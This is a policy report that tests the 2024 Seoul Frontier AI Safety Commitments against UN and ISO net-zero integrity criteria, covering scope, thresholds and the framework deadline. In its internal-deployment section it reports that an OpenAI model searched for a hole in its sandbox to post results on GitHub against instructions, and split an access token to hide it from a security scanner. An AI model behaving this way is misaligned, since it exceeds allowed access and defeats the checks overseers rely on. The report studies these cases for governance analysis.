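# Credibility Criteria for Voluntary Pledges: Net-Zero Integrity Rules Applied to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments

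## Net-zero integrity criteria and the Seoul commitments

Integrity criteria are tests that a voluntary pledge must pass before outsiders have reason to believe it. They are well developed in climate policy, where thousands of companies, investors, cities and regions have promised to bring their greenhouse gas emissions to net zero. In November 2022, a UN expert group and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, each published an account of what makes such a promise credible. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen AI companies made voluntary promises about severe risks from their most capable models. Progress is easier to measure for one kind of pledge than the other, but both have a weakness in that the company that makes the promise also does most of the work of interpreting it, reporting on it and deciding whether it has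 kept it.

### Net zero and the spread of pledges

Net zero is the point at which human greenhouse gas emissions have fallen as close to zero as possible and permanent removals balance whatever remains. The idea goes back to the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which governments called for a balance between sources of emissions and sinks, such as forests, that absorb them. A company that pledges net zero commits to cutting its emissions and, by its target year, using removals to balance its residual emissions, meaning those it has no feasible way to eliminate.

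Companies sort their emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers their own operations, Scope 2 the energy they buy, and Scope 3 everything else in the value chain, from suppliers to the customers who use the product. ISO points out in its guidance on a new net-zero standard that Scope 3 makes up the largest share for many organisations. A company whose pledge covers only Scopes 1 and 2 can therefore leave out most of its emissions.

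Anyone can compare a company's net-zero target with the emission pathways assessed by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science. Across the broad set of pathways that limit warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot, greenhouse gas emissions fall to 43% below their 2019 level by 2030. The UN expert group adopted a larger cut, 50% below the 2020 level, based on the pathways least likely to overshoot. AI developers have no equivalent external benchmark, and this difference affects almost every criterion.

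Net-zero pledges multiplied quickly after 2020, but their quality lagged behind. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025), which covers more than 4,000 countries, regions, cities and companies, counts 769 with net-zero or similar targets in December 2020 and at least 1,935 in September 2025. Net Zero Tracker's earlier *Intent to integrity* (2022) called the volume and robustness of targets outside national governments "alarmingly weak". The UN High-Level Expert Group's *Integrity Matters* (2022) reported that about a third of the world's largest listed businesses had made net-zero commitments, but only half of those showed how the target fitted into their corporate strategy.

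### The UN expert group

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up the High-Level Expert Group on the Net Zero Emissions Commitments of Non-State Entities on 31 March 2022. According to the United Nations' *Integrity Matters* page, its task was to develop "stronger and clearer standards" for pledges by businesses, investors, cities and regions, and to speed up their implementation. *Experts issue guide to prevent net zero greenwashing by non-state actors*, a news item from the sustainable-development think tank IISD, attributes the group's appointment to a "surplus of confusion and deficit of credibility".

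The group had seventeen members under Catherine McKenna, a former Canadian environment minister. They included a former governor of China's central bank, a board member of the insurer Allianz, a Spanish financial regulator and a veteran of Greenpeace, all serving in a personal capacity. Over seven months they held more than 40 consultations with over 500 organisations and received nearly 300 written submissions. They released the report at the COP27 climate conference on 8 November 2022 and replaced it ten days later with a corrected version. The report gives their collective view, though they did not claim to agree unanimously on every finding.

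The UN High-Level Expert Group saw several problems with net-zero pledges, of which greenwashing was only one. Some organisations had not acted on their pledges. Some may have underestimated the task or understood net zero differently from everyone else, and some may never have meant to reach the goal and wanted only the good press. Many others were acting in good faith but did not know what a pledge required or lacked the means to deliver it. Criteria therefore had to expose insincere pledges and also teach well-meaning organisations what a pledge involved. The group also feared that weak pledges would discredit strong ones. If every company could call itself "net zero aligned" on its own definition, companies that did the hard work would gain nothing from it.

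The group put forward five principles:

- ambition, in the form of significant near- and medium-term cuts on the way to global net zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050
- integrity, which an organisation demonstrates by bringing its actions and investments into line with its commitments
- "radical transparency", through comparable data on plans and progress
- credibility, from plans that follow the science and from accountability to third parties
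- equity and justice in all actions

Ten recommendations turn these into tasks. In outline:

1. Announcing a pledge: the leadership makes the pledge in public, for the whole organisation, with interim targets and a plan.
2. Setting targets: the organisation sets short-, medium- and long-term targets for absolute emissions across its value chain.
3. Using voluntary credits: it cuts its own emissions first, and does not count purchased carbon credits towards its interim targets.
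4. Creating a transition plan: it publishes the actions by which it will meet its targets, updates the plan every five years and reports progress annually.
5. Phasing out fossil fuels: it sets specific targets for ending its use or support of fossil fuels and funds a shift to renewable energy.
6. Aligning lobbying: it lobbies for climate action and not against it.
7. People and nature: organisations with heavy land use stop converting natural ecosystems, and financial institutions stop funding deforestation.
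8. Transparency and accountability: the organisation discloses its emissions, targets, plans and progress every year, and independent third parties verify the cuts it reports.
9. Investing in just transitions: companies, banks and governments take on more risk to finance clean energy in developing countries.
10. The road to regulation: regulators turn voluntary norms into binding rules, starting with the largest corporate emitters.

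The tenth recommendation shows that the group did not think better voluntary pledges would be enough. Its members wrote that verification and enforcement are difficult among volunteers, that many large companies had made no pledge, and that regulation would "ultimately" have to put companies on an equal footing. They meant the criteria to serve until then. They also wrote that an organisation should count as "net zero aligned" only while it is meeting its interim targets, and as "net zero" only after it has reached its long-term target, with an independent third party checking its reports in both cases.

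At Guterres's request, the group followed up in 2024 with a progress report, Climate and Nature Solutions' *Integrity Matters: The Hard Work is Now*, and later produced a final one, "Winning the Future". The 2022 recommendations remain the base text.

### The ISO guidelines and draft ISO 14060

ISO's *Net Zero Guidelines* (2022), formally IWA 42:2022, came out in the same month as the UN report. IWA stands for International Workshop Agreement, a quick procedure outside ISO's committee structure in which individual participants approve a text by consensus. The British Standards Institution (BSI) hosted the workshop online in September 2022. ISO aligned the scope of the guidelines with the UN group's objectives, but the workshop approved the text before the group reported, so neither document implements the other. They still overlap heavily, and both cover leadership, interim and long-term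 targets, action plans, residual emissions, fair shares and public reporting.

The chief difference is that ISO's net-zero guidelines contain no requirements, which ISO's drafting rules express with "shall". The rules use "should" for recommendations and "may" for permissions. An organisation can therefore follow the guidelines closely or loosely, and an auditor has nothing to certify. As a workshop agreement, the guidelines can exist for at most six years, so ISO must withdraw them or convert them into another kind of document by November 2028.

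ISO has chosen to turn the recommendations into requirements that a checker can test, in its draft standard ISO 14060, *Net zero aligned organizations* (2026). BSI and its Colombian counterpart ICONTEC lead the working group, which ISO (2026) describes as one of the largest in its history. Oxford Net Zero, a research group that helped to convene the original guidelines, reports in *ISO Net Zero Draft International Standard now available for public consultation* (2026) that delegates from over 100 countries held 15 international meetings over two years and worked through almost 5,000 comments before they agreed to release the draft.

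Under the draft, an organisation can make four kinds of claim, each with its own conditions. A "net zero aspiration" means that it has started, and that it will set targets and write a plan. A "net zero aligned transition plan" means that it has set the targets, written the plan and committed to carrying it out. "Net zero aligned progress" means that it is meeting its interim targets or taking permitted remedial action, and "net zero achievement" means that it has reached net zero and intends to maintain it. Every claim needs both validation (a check that the assumptions behind plans are reasonable) and verification (a check that reported results are reliable). The separate terms usefully distinguish companies that have only stated an intention from those with a record of results.

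The draft is not yet a standard. National standards bodies had from 17 June to 9 September 2026 to comment and vote, with one vote per country, and news coverage up to early October 2026 does not appear to include a result. A favourable vote would not settle the wording, because the working group must still resolve the comments. Linklaters' *ISO consults on draft international net zero standard* warned businesses that the final text might change. The requirements of draft ISO 14060 therefore show where a large international group had reached consensus by mid-2026, but they carry less authority than those of a published standard.

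### The Seoul commitments

This report applies the UN and ISO criteria to a pledge, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the summit, as a successor to agreements reached at the first such summit, at Bletchley Park in England. Nine of the original signatories were American: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Inflection AI. The other seven were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The UK government added organisations to the list on 7 February 2025, days before the next summit, in Paris.

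The commitments apply to frontier AI, which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Signatories affirm existing practices, such as red-teaming (attacking their own models to find weaknesses) and protecting model weights from theft. They also promise one dated deliverable, a published safety framework that explains how the developer will assess and manage severe risks, due by the Paris summit of February 2025. Eight numbered paragraphs, grouped under three outcomes, describe what signatories will do and what the framework must cover.

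Outcome 1 is that organisations effectively identify, assess and manage risks.

- Paragraph I: they assess the risks of their frontier models across the life cycle, before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- Paragraph II: they set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close a model is to a breach.
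- Paragraph III: they say how they will find and apply mitigations that keep risks within the thresholds.
- Paragraph IV: they set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. They continue only if they assess that residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, would stay below it, and "in the extreme" they do not develop or deploy the model at all.
- Paragraph V: they keep investing in their ability to do all this, and take account of emerging best practice and international standards.

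Outcome 2 is accountability.

- Paragraph VI: they adhere to paragraphs I to V, and to that end maintain internal governance, assign roles and provide sufficient resources.

Outcome 3 is appropriate transparency towards outsiders, including governments.

- Paragraph VII: they publish how they are implementing the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They share the more detailed material with trusted actors such as their home governments.
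- Paragraph VIII: they explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it.

The UK government's (2024) press release highlighted the extreme case in paragraph IV, in which companies promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot sufficiently mitigate. This is a striking commitment, but its qualifications deserve as much attention. Each company sets its own thresholds under paragraph II and judges for itself under paragraph IV whether a model would exceed them.

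ISO's distinction between "shall" and "should" helps in reading the rest. The Seoul text introduces each group of paragraphs with "they will", which is close to a requirement. But much of the detail within the paragraphs uses only "should", including the provisions for outside input on thresholds and evaluations by independent bodies. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times. Paragraph VIII has the oddest wording, since a company could satisfy it by explaining that no outsider takes part.

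An opening passage of the Seoul commitments also lets signatories change their approaches as the science develops, provided they publish the changes and explain them. The UN group similarly expected climate planners to update their plans often, because nobody can predict the path to 2050. In AI, it is harder to tell whether a revision refines a pledge or weakens it, because there is no fixed external target like the 2030 emissions cut to compare it with.

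### How the comparison works

No published work appears to have tested the Seoul commitments against the full set of climate criteria. This section compares them one criterion at a time, starting from the UN recommendation and using the ISO documents where they are more exact, and then applies two tests.

The first concerns the text of the commitments. A criterion is met if a company that kept all its Seoul commitments would satisfy it. It is partly met if the commitments address the subject but omit a main element or leave it to the company's discretion. It is absent if a company could keep all the commitments without doing anything about the subject.

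The second test concerns conduct: what signatories published, reported, stopped or lobbied for after May 2024. Its result can differ from the first test's, because a developer may commission an outside audit it never promised or break a promise that the text states clearly. The UN group made the same distinction when it asked that claims of alignment rest on "actions, not just announcements". This report names the assessors when a verdict comes from a published assessment. The other verdicts are judgements based on reading the documents, and a reader who weighs the wording differently may disagree.

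Applying these criteria to the AI companies is arguably unfair where the criteria depend on measurement, above all for the one on targets. The science of measuring AI risk is far less settled than greenhouse gas accounting, and the Seoul summit followed the Bletchley one by about six months, whereas seven years passed between the Paris Agreement and the first UN criteria for net-zero pledges. There is much less reason to call the other criteria unfair, because a company does not need mature science to name the part of its business that a pledge covers, publish a report each year, or refrain from lobbying against the rules it says it wants.

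Six of the ten recommendations have a direct counterpart in AI. Recommendation 1, on announcing a pledge for the entire organisation, raises the question of which companies, models and activities the Seoul commitments cover. Recommendation 2, on targets, corresponds to risk thresholds and the dates or events that trigger action. Recommendation 4, on transition plans, corresponds to the safety framework, since both documents explain how an organisation will meet its pledge. Recommendations 6, 8 and 10, on lobbying, on reporting and verification, and on the move to regulation, carry over almost unchanged because they are not specific to greenhouse gases.

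Two recommendations carry over only loosely. Recommendation 3 covers carbon credits, which let a company pay for emission cuts or removals elsewhere. AI has no market in which a developer can offset the risk of its own model by paying for reductions elsewhere. The nearest equivalent would be a company citing its spending on safety research, or the good its products do, as compensation for a model above its threshold. The Seoul text mentions both kinds of activity in its list of existing practices, but nothing in paragraph IV allows a signatory to set them against residual risk. Recommendation 5 calls on organisations to phase out fossil fuel use, an activity incompatible with the net-zero goal. The Seoul commitments name no such activity. Their closest equivalent is the conditional promise to stop, which permits any model until a company finds that it cannot bring the risk below the threshold.

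Recommendations 7 and 9 concern the just transition, the demand that the move away from fossil fuels treat workers, local communities and poorer countries fairly. This comparison leaves them out. AI raises its own distributional questions, about jobs and access to the technology, but the signatories wrote their frameworks for severe risks. A fairness test would return "absent" for every framework without showing whether the promises the signatories did make are credible. However, equity is one of the UN group's five principles, and the experts who drafted ISO 14060 wrote fairness into the requirements on targets and other matters instead of keeping the earlier guidelines' separate clause on just transition. They treat fairness as part of a good pledge, so a comparison that omits it can assess only the credibility of the Seoul commitments.

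## Which companies, models and activities the pledge covers

### The climate rule

A company can keep a pledge and change very little if the pledge covers only a small part of its activities. The United Nations expert group therefore asked each company's leadership to pledge for the entire organisation, with targets for all three scopes of emissions in every country where it works. A bank had to count the emissions its services facilitate. A company short of Scope 3 data had to explain what estimates it was using or how it was getting the data, and report anything it still left out.

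A company can keep a net-zero pledge while its total emissions rise if the pledge covers only some of them. Suppose a carmaker's yearly emissions total 100 units: 2 from burning gas in its factories (Scope 1), 3 from generating the electricity it buys (Scope 2), and 95 from making its steel and running its customers' cars (Scope 3). The carmaker pledges net zero for Scopes 1 and 2 and brings both to zero by switching to clean heat and power. Over the same years it sells 10% more of the same cars, so its Scope 3 emissions rise to 104.5. Its total emissions are then 4.5% higher than when it started.

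AI safety reporting has no equivalent of emissions scopes, but a safety pledge, like a net-zero pledge, can miss most of the problem if it leaves out important companies, models or activities.

### Signatories and non-signatories

The Seoul commitments are public, and the signatories are organisations, as the climate rule requires, although the text has no clause on subsidiaries. It is less clear who made the promise for each company, because the text names companies but no individuals. The best evidence is the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), which quotes representatives of thirteen of the sixteen original signatories. Only three of them were chief executives, those of Zhipu.ai, Cohere and the Technology Innovation Institute. The release also quotes Microsoft's president, a co-founder of Inflection AI,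 policy or legal executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and Google DeepMind, and a safety adviser from xAI. It quotes nobody from Mistral AI, Naver or Samsung.

The Seoul commitments only partly meet the climate rule's requirement that leaders put their own names to a pledge, so that everyone knows who is answerable for it. However, a quotation does not show who signed, and a head of global affairs presumably had the chief executive's approval.

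Even if a pledge covers a whole organisation on paper, the organisation's safety framework may not. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, lists an "on-device" AI safety framework published by Samsung. Judging by the name, the framework applies to AI that runs on phones and other appliances, and it is unclear how it would apply to a large model in a data centre.

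Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined the pledge in February 2025, MLex (2025) reported. This brought the total to twenty signatories, of which three are Chinese. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, two of the most important Chinese developers, had not signed as of November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. Tencent and Moonshot are also not on the list.

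Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the organisers approached several Chinese companies before the summit, and he doubts that lack of interest explains why more did not sign. In December 2024 DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments, announced by a think tank under China's industry ministry. These resemble the Seoul text on red-teaming, transparency and internal organisation, sometimes in identical language, and add a line on safety measures for open-source models. But Singer finds that the Seoul commitments, unlike the Chinese ones, are built around red lines and what a company does when it reaches them. DeepSeek has therefore promised to test its models for severe risks but has not made the central Seoul promise to stop if it cannot control those risks.

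These gaps do not make any signatory's own promise less credible, since the climate rule requires only that a pledge cover the whole organisation that makes it. But they limit what the pledges can achieve together, probably more than similar gaps do in climate policy. If one steelmaker refuses to cut its emissions, the others' cuts still lower the total, but a single developer that releases a dangerous model without safeguards could cause the harm that twenty others had taken care to avoid.

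### The definition of frontier AI

A model counts as frontier AI only if it is general-purpose and at least matches the most advanced models.

The first test excludes specialised systems, even dangerous ones. A model that only designs proteins or viruses is not general-purpose, so a signatory could build one without assessing it under the commitments. Some companies, such as G42 of Abu Dhabi, have gone further than the commitments require. Excerpts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) show that G42's framework also addresses biological design tools, which the company treats as a risk that needs new safeguards.

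The second test is stranger because its threshold rises as the best models improve. Suppose that a model released in January is the best in the world and can give real help to someone building a biological weapon. By December, several better models exist. A signatory that then releases a model equal to the January one could argue that the pledge doesn't cover it because it no longer matches the most advanced models, even though it would help the weapon-builder just as much. In greenhouse gas accounting, a company's emissions count regardless of how much its competitors emit.

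Each company decides for itself whether its models qualify. The definition contains no list of models, test score or computing threshold, and it does not specify whether "the most advanced models" include those that developers do not release. The duty to test applies only to models that are capable enough, yet a company may need to test a model thoroughly to learn how capable it is. A cautious developer would assume that its model is covered until the results come in, but a less cautious one could decide early that it has no frontier model and publish nothing about the decision. Smaller signatories might conclude in good faith that they have no frontier model, and METR has drafted a sample framework for "pre-frontier" developers.

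A flexible definition is reasonable because a fixed threshold for computing power would soon be out of date, and a pledge that covered every chatbot would waste effort on harmless ones. The climate rule also allows omissions, but the organisation has to report them. The Seoul commitments fall well short of this UN criterion because they do not require signatories to name the models they leave out or explain why.

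### Training, testing, release and use

For the models that do qualify, coverage varies with the stage of the model's life.

| Stage | Wording of the Seoul commitments | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Signatories assess risks before and during training, "as appropriate" | Named, but qualified |
| Testing | They affirm red-teaming as current practice, and should consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate" | Named as a source of evidence, not as a source of risk |
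| Internal deployment | No mention, though the text refers throughout to "developing and deploying" | Unclear |
| Release | They assess risks before deploying a model | Named without qualification |
| Use by customers | Assessments should consider "foreseeable use and misuse" | Named, as a recommendation |
| Openly published weights | They protect "unreleased" weights; there is no provision for weights they choose to publish | Unclear |

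Release has the firmest wording. For training, "as appropriate" lets each company decide whether an early assessment is worth doing.

The pledge's approach to testing is outdated. Its drafters saw evaluations as a way to discover risks, which was natural in 2024, but a capable model can also do damage while a developer is evaluating it. After agents under evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities.

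Customers' use of a model is the closest equivalent to the petrol emissions in the carmaker's Scope 3. A developer does not control how people use its model, just as a carmaker does not control how far people drive, but both pledges ask the company to take account of that use. The Seoul commitments cover only the use of a company's own models. Nvidia contributes to frontier AI mostly by selling chips to other developers, and those sales are outside its pledge. Other companies' models that Amazon or Microsoft may host in their data centres also appear to be outside their pledges. A full value-chain rule would include both the chip sales and the hosted models, at least for reporting.

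It is less clear how the pledge applies to openly published weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has a copy can run the model, retrain it and strip out its safeguards. Several signatories publish theirs. In the press release on the summit, Meta praised its own open-source Llama 3 and the Technology Innovation Institute said it was committed to open source. The most natural reading is that publishing weights counts as deployment, so the company must first assess the risks, including foreseeable misuse. But under paragraph V, signatories should also monitor whether their mitigations remain adequate and add more if necessary. The commitments do not address the fact that a company can do this for a model it runs on its own computers but cannot recall copies of weights it has published.

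The UN group faced a related problem with oil fields and coal mines. It asked companies leaving fossil fuels to avoid selling these assets, because a sale removes the emissions from the seller's books without reducing them.

### Internal deployment

Developers often use a new model for their own coding and research well before the public can use it. An early criticism of the Seoul commitments was that they contain nothing about this internal deployment, although much of the danger may come from companies using AI to develop more AI.

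The Frontier AI Safety Commitments cover models used only inside a company, although they do not explicitly mention internal use. The text does not limit "deploy" to deployment outside the company, and engineers commonly use the word for internal use as well. Even if a signatory interprets "deploy" as "release", a model used internally must then still be in development, and paragraph IV restricts further development as well as deployment once risks reach a threshold.

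The timing requirement is weak because the commitments unconditionally require an assessment only before deployment. A signatory that equates deployment with release can let its whole staff use a finished model for months and assess it the week before launch. It would have to defend that delay against the general wording of paragraph I, which calls for assessment "across the AI lifecycle", but it would not have missed any specific deadline.

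OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work on its own for very long periods, which had already disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave staff limited, monitored access and then saw behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed. In one task, the model was looking for a faster way to train a small language model and had been told to post its results only on the company's internal Slack. The public benchmark's rules called for a submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to block outside access, and then made the submission on GitHub.

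In another task, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from the evaluation's servers. When a security scanner blocked it for using an access token, it hid the token from the scanner by splitting it into two disguised pieces and reassembling them later.

OpenAI paused internal deployment. It built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows each task from start to finish and can stop it. It then replayed a small set of the earlier tasks. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access several weeks before publishing its account, which is the basis for everything described here.

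A pledge that applied only to model releases would not have covered any of this, because the model was still internal. Yet its actions had already affected people outside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants had seen the training method and used it in their own record attempts. The leak seems to have harmed nobody, but a model could publish something more harmful the same way.

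On the reading above, the Seoul commitments cover a model at this stage, but they probably did not oblige OpenAI to pause. The duties in paragraph IV begin when a model's risks reach a threshold, and OpenAI did not report that this one had. The closest provision is the recommendation in paragraph V to keep checking whether mitigations are adequate. OpenAI's conduct in this case was better than the text required.

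Safety frameworks could settle what the Seoul text leaves open, but they differ. OpenAI's framework, in the version METR quotes, has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs security controls during development and safeguards against severe harm before deployment. OpenAI must have safeguards against severe harm during development only for models at the "Critical" level, whether or not it plans to release them. OpenAI cited this rule when the Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed companies about internal deployment, and added that it had no Critical models. By August 2026, it had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

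Google DeepMind has since added internal deployment to its framework, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) counts as progress. When METR compared twelve frameworks in December 2025, those of Amazon and xAI set conditions for halting deployment but not development, so whether the companies had to stop using a dangerous model internally depended on what they meant by "deployment". xAI has since updated its framework.

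Practice varied just as much in the 2025 survey. One company had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment, while another required the same effort as for external release. Two restricted staff access to "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. One company said outside testers had finished their work before broad internal deployment, and another said they had finished after it. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute still advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than afterwards. The Institute based this advice on evidence gathered before OpenAI published its account of the pause.

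## Risk thresholds, deadlines and interim targets

### The climate rule for targets

A company that pledges net zero by 2050 has decades in which nobody can show that it has broken its promise. The UN High-Level Expert Group therefore asked organisations to set their first interim targets within a year of pledging and later ones in steps of five years or less, beginning with 2025, 2030 and 2035. The targets apply to absolute emissions, so a carmaker cannot meet them by cutting emissions per car while selling more cars. They must also be at least as demanding as the IPCC pathways that limit warming to 1.5 °C.

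Interim targets matter in climate policy because warming depends on total emissions over time. Two companies that each emit 100 units a year in 2025 can both keep a promise to reach zero in 2050 but emit different totals along the way. A company that cuts its emissions by the same amount every year emits 1,250 units. One that changes nothing until 2045, then cuts steadily to zero over five years, emits 2,250 units, or 80% more.

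Draft ISO 14060 applies this reasoning directly to Scope 1 emissions. A company calculates an emissions budget for the whole period from its base year to its net-zero year and must stay within it. The draft is looser than the UN rule on timing. The first interim target can be at most five years away, which ISO says focuses companies on near-term action and fits their planning cycles. Later targets can be up to ten years apart, so a company could have targets for 2031 and 2041 with none in between.

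### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

The closest thing to a target in the Seoul commitments is the threshold in paragraph II. Unlike a climate target, which a company has to reach, the threshold is a level of risk that a company must not exceed.

The text recommends that home governments and other trusted actors help define the thresholds, and that companies give specific examples of intolerable situations. Companies can base a threshold on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. According to the UK government text, "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

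Most companies chose capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do before any safeguards. METR found them in nine of the twelve frameworks it compared in December 2025; those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia had none. The nine differed even where they addressed the same danger, such as help with biological weapons:

- Anthropic's threshold was a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
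- OpenAI's "High" level was meaningful help to novices in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021.
- Google DeepMind's threshold was help to actors with low to medium resources that added expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.
- Microsoft had four levels, from low to critical. Meaningful help to a medium-skilled person with a known weapon counted as high.

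A model could cross one of these thresholds and not another. They are also hard to rank from strict to lax, because each assumes a different attacker, baseline or amount of help. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed at the end of the Seoul summit to develop shared risk thresholds, including for when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without appropriate mitigations. A year and a half later, the companies in METR's comparison were still using their own thresholds.

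The choice of baseline resembles the choice between absolute and relative emissions targets. OpenAI's comparison with 2021 works like a base year in greenhouse gas accounting because it stays fixed as later models improve. But in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study from the risk-management organisation SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards collectively. If five companies release models one after another, and each model increases the danger by 10% over the one before, every company can describe its own contribution as small, yet the danger after the fifth release is 61% higher than at the start.

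### Thresholds without a scientific pathway

A sceptic could argue that the comparison with climate pledges fails because AI developers choose their own risk thresholds. AI has no equivalent of the IPCC's pathways, so a developer that stays below its own threshold may only have picked a lenient one.

A climate target is useful partly because it has an external benchmark and partly because outsiders can check whether the company met it. Outsiders can also check whether a company has kept to a risk threshold, even without an external benchmark, if the company defines the threshold precisely enough to test and publishes its reasons for choosing it.

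Stelling and colleagues show how this could work with a method adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A developer first states its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then picks one measurable sign of danger and one measurable sign of protection, and sets the level of protection required once the danger sign reaches a given level. For example, a developer might accept at most a one in 10,000 chance per year that its model contributes to an attack killing 1,000 people. Its rule might be that if the model scores above 60% on a test of laboratory skills, expert attackers must fail to get dangerous help from it in at least 99% of attempts. These numbers are invented, and a real developer would have to argue in public that the two levels keep the risk within its tolerance. But once it had published the levels, an outsider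 could check the test scores against them and would notice if the developer later relaxed one.

Existing frameworks fall far short of this. All twelve companies in the SaferAI study scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, often because their thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The median score for risk analysis and evaluation as a whole was 17%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion in that area would have scored only 39%, the lowest such ceiling of the four areas studied. The scores involve judgement and measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. Still, the low ceiling suggests that the gap is partly scientific, since the equivalent figure was 75% for risk governance, where companies can borrow from other industries.

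Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds offer flexibility while the understanding of frontier risk is still developing. This is a reasonable argument against false precision, and numbers alone do not make a threshold credible. xAI's framework relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks, yet the Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that no procedure connected a breach to the company's deployment decisions. A qualitative threshold with a clear consequence would constrain a developer more than benchmarks like these.

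Testable thresholds therefore answer half of the sceptic's objection. Outsiders can use them to tell whether a company has broken its promise, but to tell whether the promise was too easy to keep, they would also need an agreed level of tolerable risk.

Climate targets also depend on agreement more than the objection assumes. Scientists can estimate the remaining global carbon budget, which draft ISO 14060 puts at around 600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020, but that estimate does not determine how much of the budget a particular cement company may use. The drafters negotiated rules for dividing the budget between sectors, and agreed that organisations in some countries could reach net zero after 2050. Governments could similarly agree on a tolerable level of AI risk before anyone can measure that risk as accurately as they can measure emissions.

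The draft also contains activity targets, which concern actions such as improving energy efficiency or ending deforestation and need not be measured in emissions. AI developers could set such targets today. For example, a developer could promise that outside testers will finish their work before staff get broad access to a model. The developer wouldn't need to work out how dangerous the model is to make this promise, and anyone with the two dates could check whether it was kept.

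Judging by their text, the Seoul commitments partly meet the UN criterion on targets. They require thresholds and recommend making them testable, but they set no external level for those thresholds and no schedule for reducing risk.

### The Paris deadline

The commitments set only one dated target, which was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit that opened on 10 February 2025. The sixteen original signatories had less than nine months to meet it, whereas the UN group allows a year for setting first targets.

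Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks long before the deadline. METR compared all three in August 2024, and Anthropic's first version dates from September 2023, before the Seoul summit. Other companies published close to the deadline. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, a newsletter written in Paris during the summit, Wildeford listed new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, and saw them as a sign that the industry took its commitments seriously.

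| Record on the framework | Original signatories | Signatories that joined by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published by August 2024 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | |
| Published around the Paris summit | Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (a draft) | |
| On METR's list by March 2025 | Cohere, Naver | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published a document of another kind | IBM, Samsung | |
| No framework by December 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | 01.ai, MiniMax |

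Nvidia was slightly late. An early version of METR's list, which already included xAI's draft, shows no framework for Nvidia, but Nvidia had one by March 2025. The delay is hard to blame on Nvidia because it had joined the pledge only in February. IBM summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung published its framework for on-device AI, but METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks.

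On 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline, the technology watchdog The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled all components of the commitment. Meta and xAI were among the ten, even though both had released frameworks. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. The grades reflect its own marking scheme, and several companies have since revised their frameworks, so the grades are best read as a record of where companies stood at the deadline.

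METR counted the same twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025 as it had in March. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise found that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not honoured the commitment. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index used evidence up to early June, almost sixteen months after the deadline. The institute reported that Z.ai, formerly Zhipu.ai, still had no published framework, and it told both Z.ai and Mistral to publish a full one.

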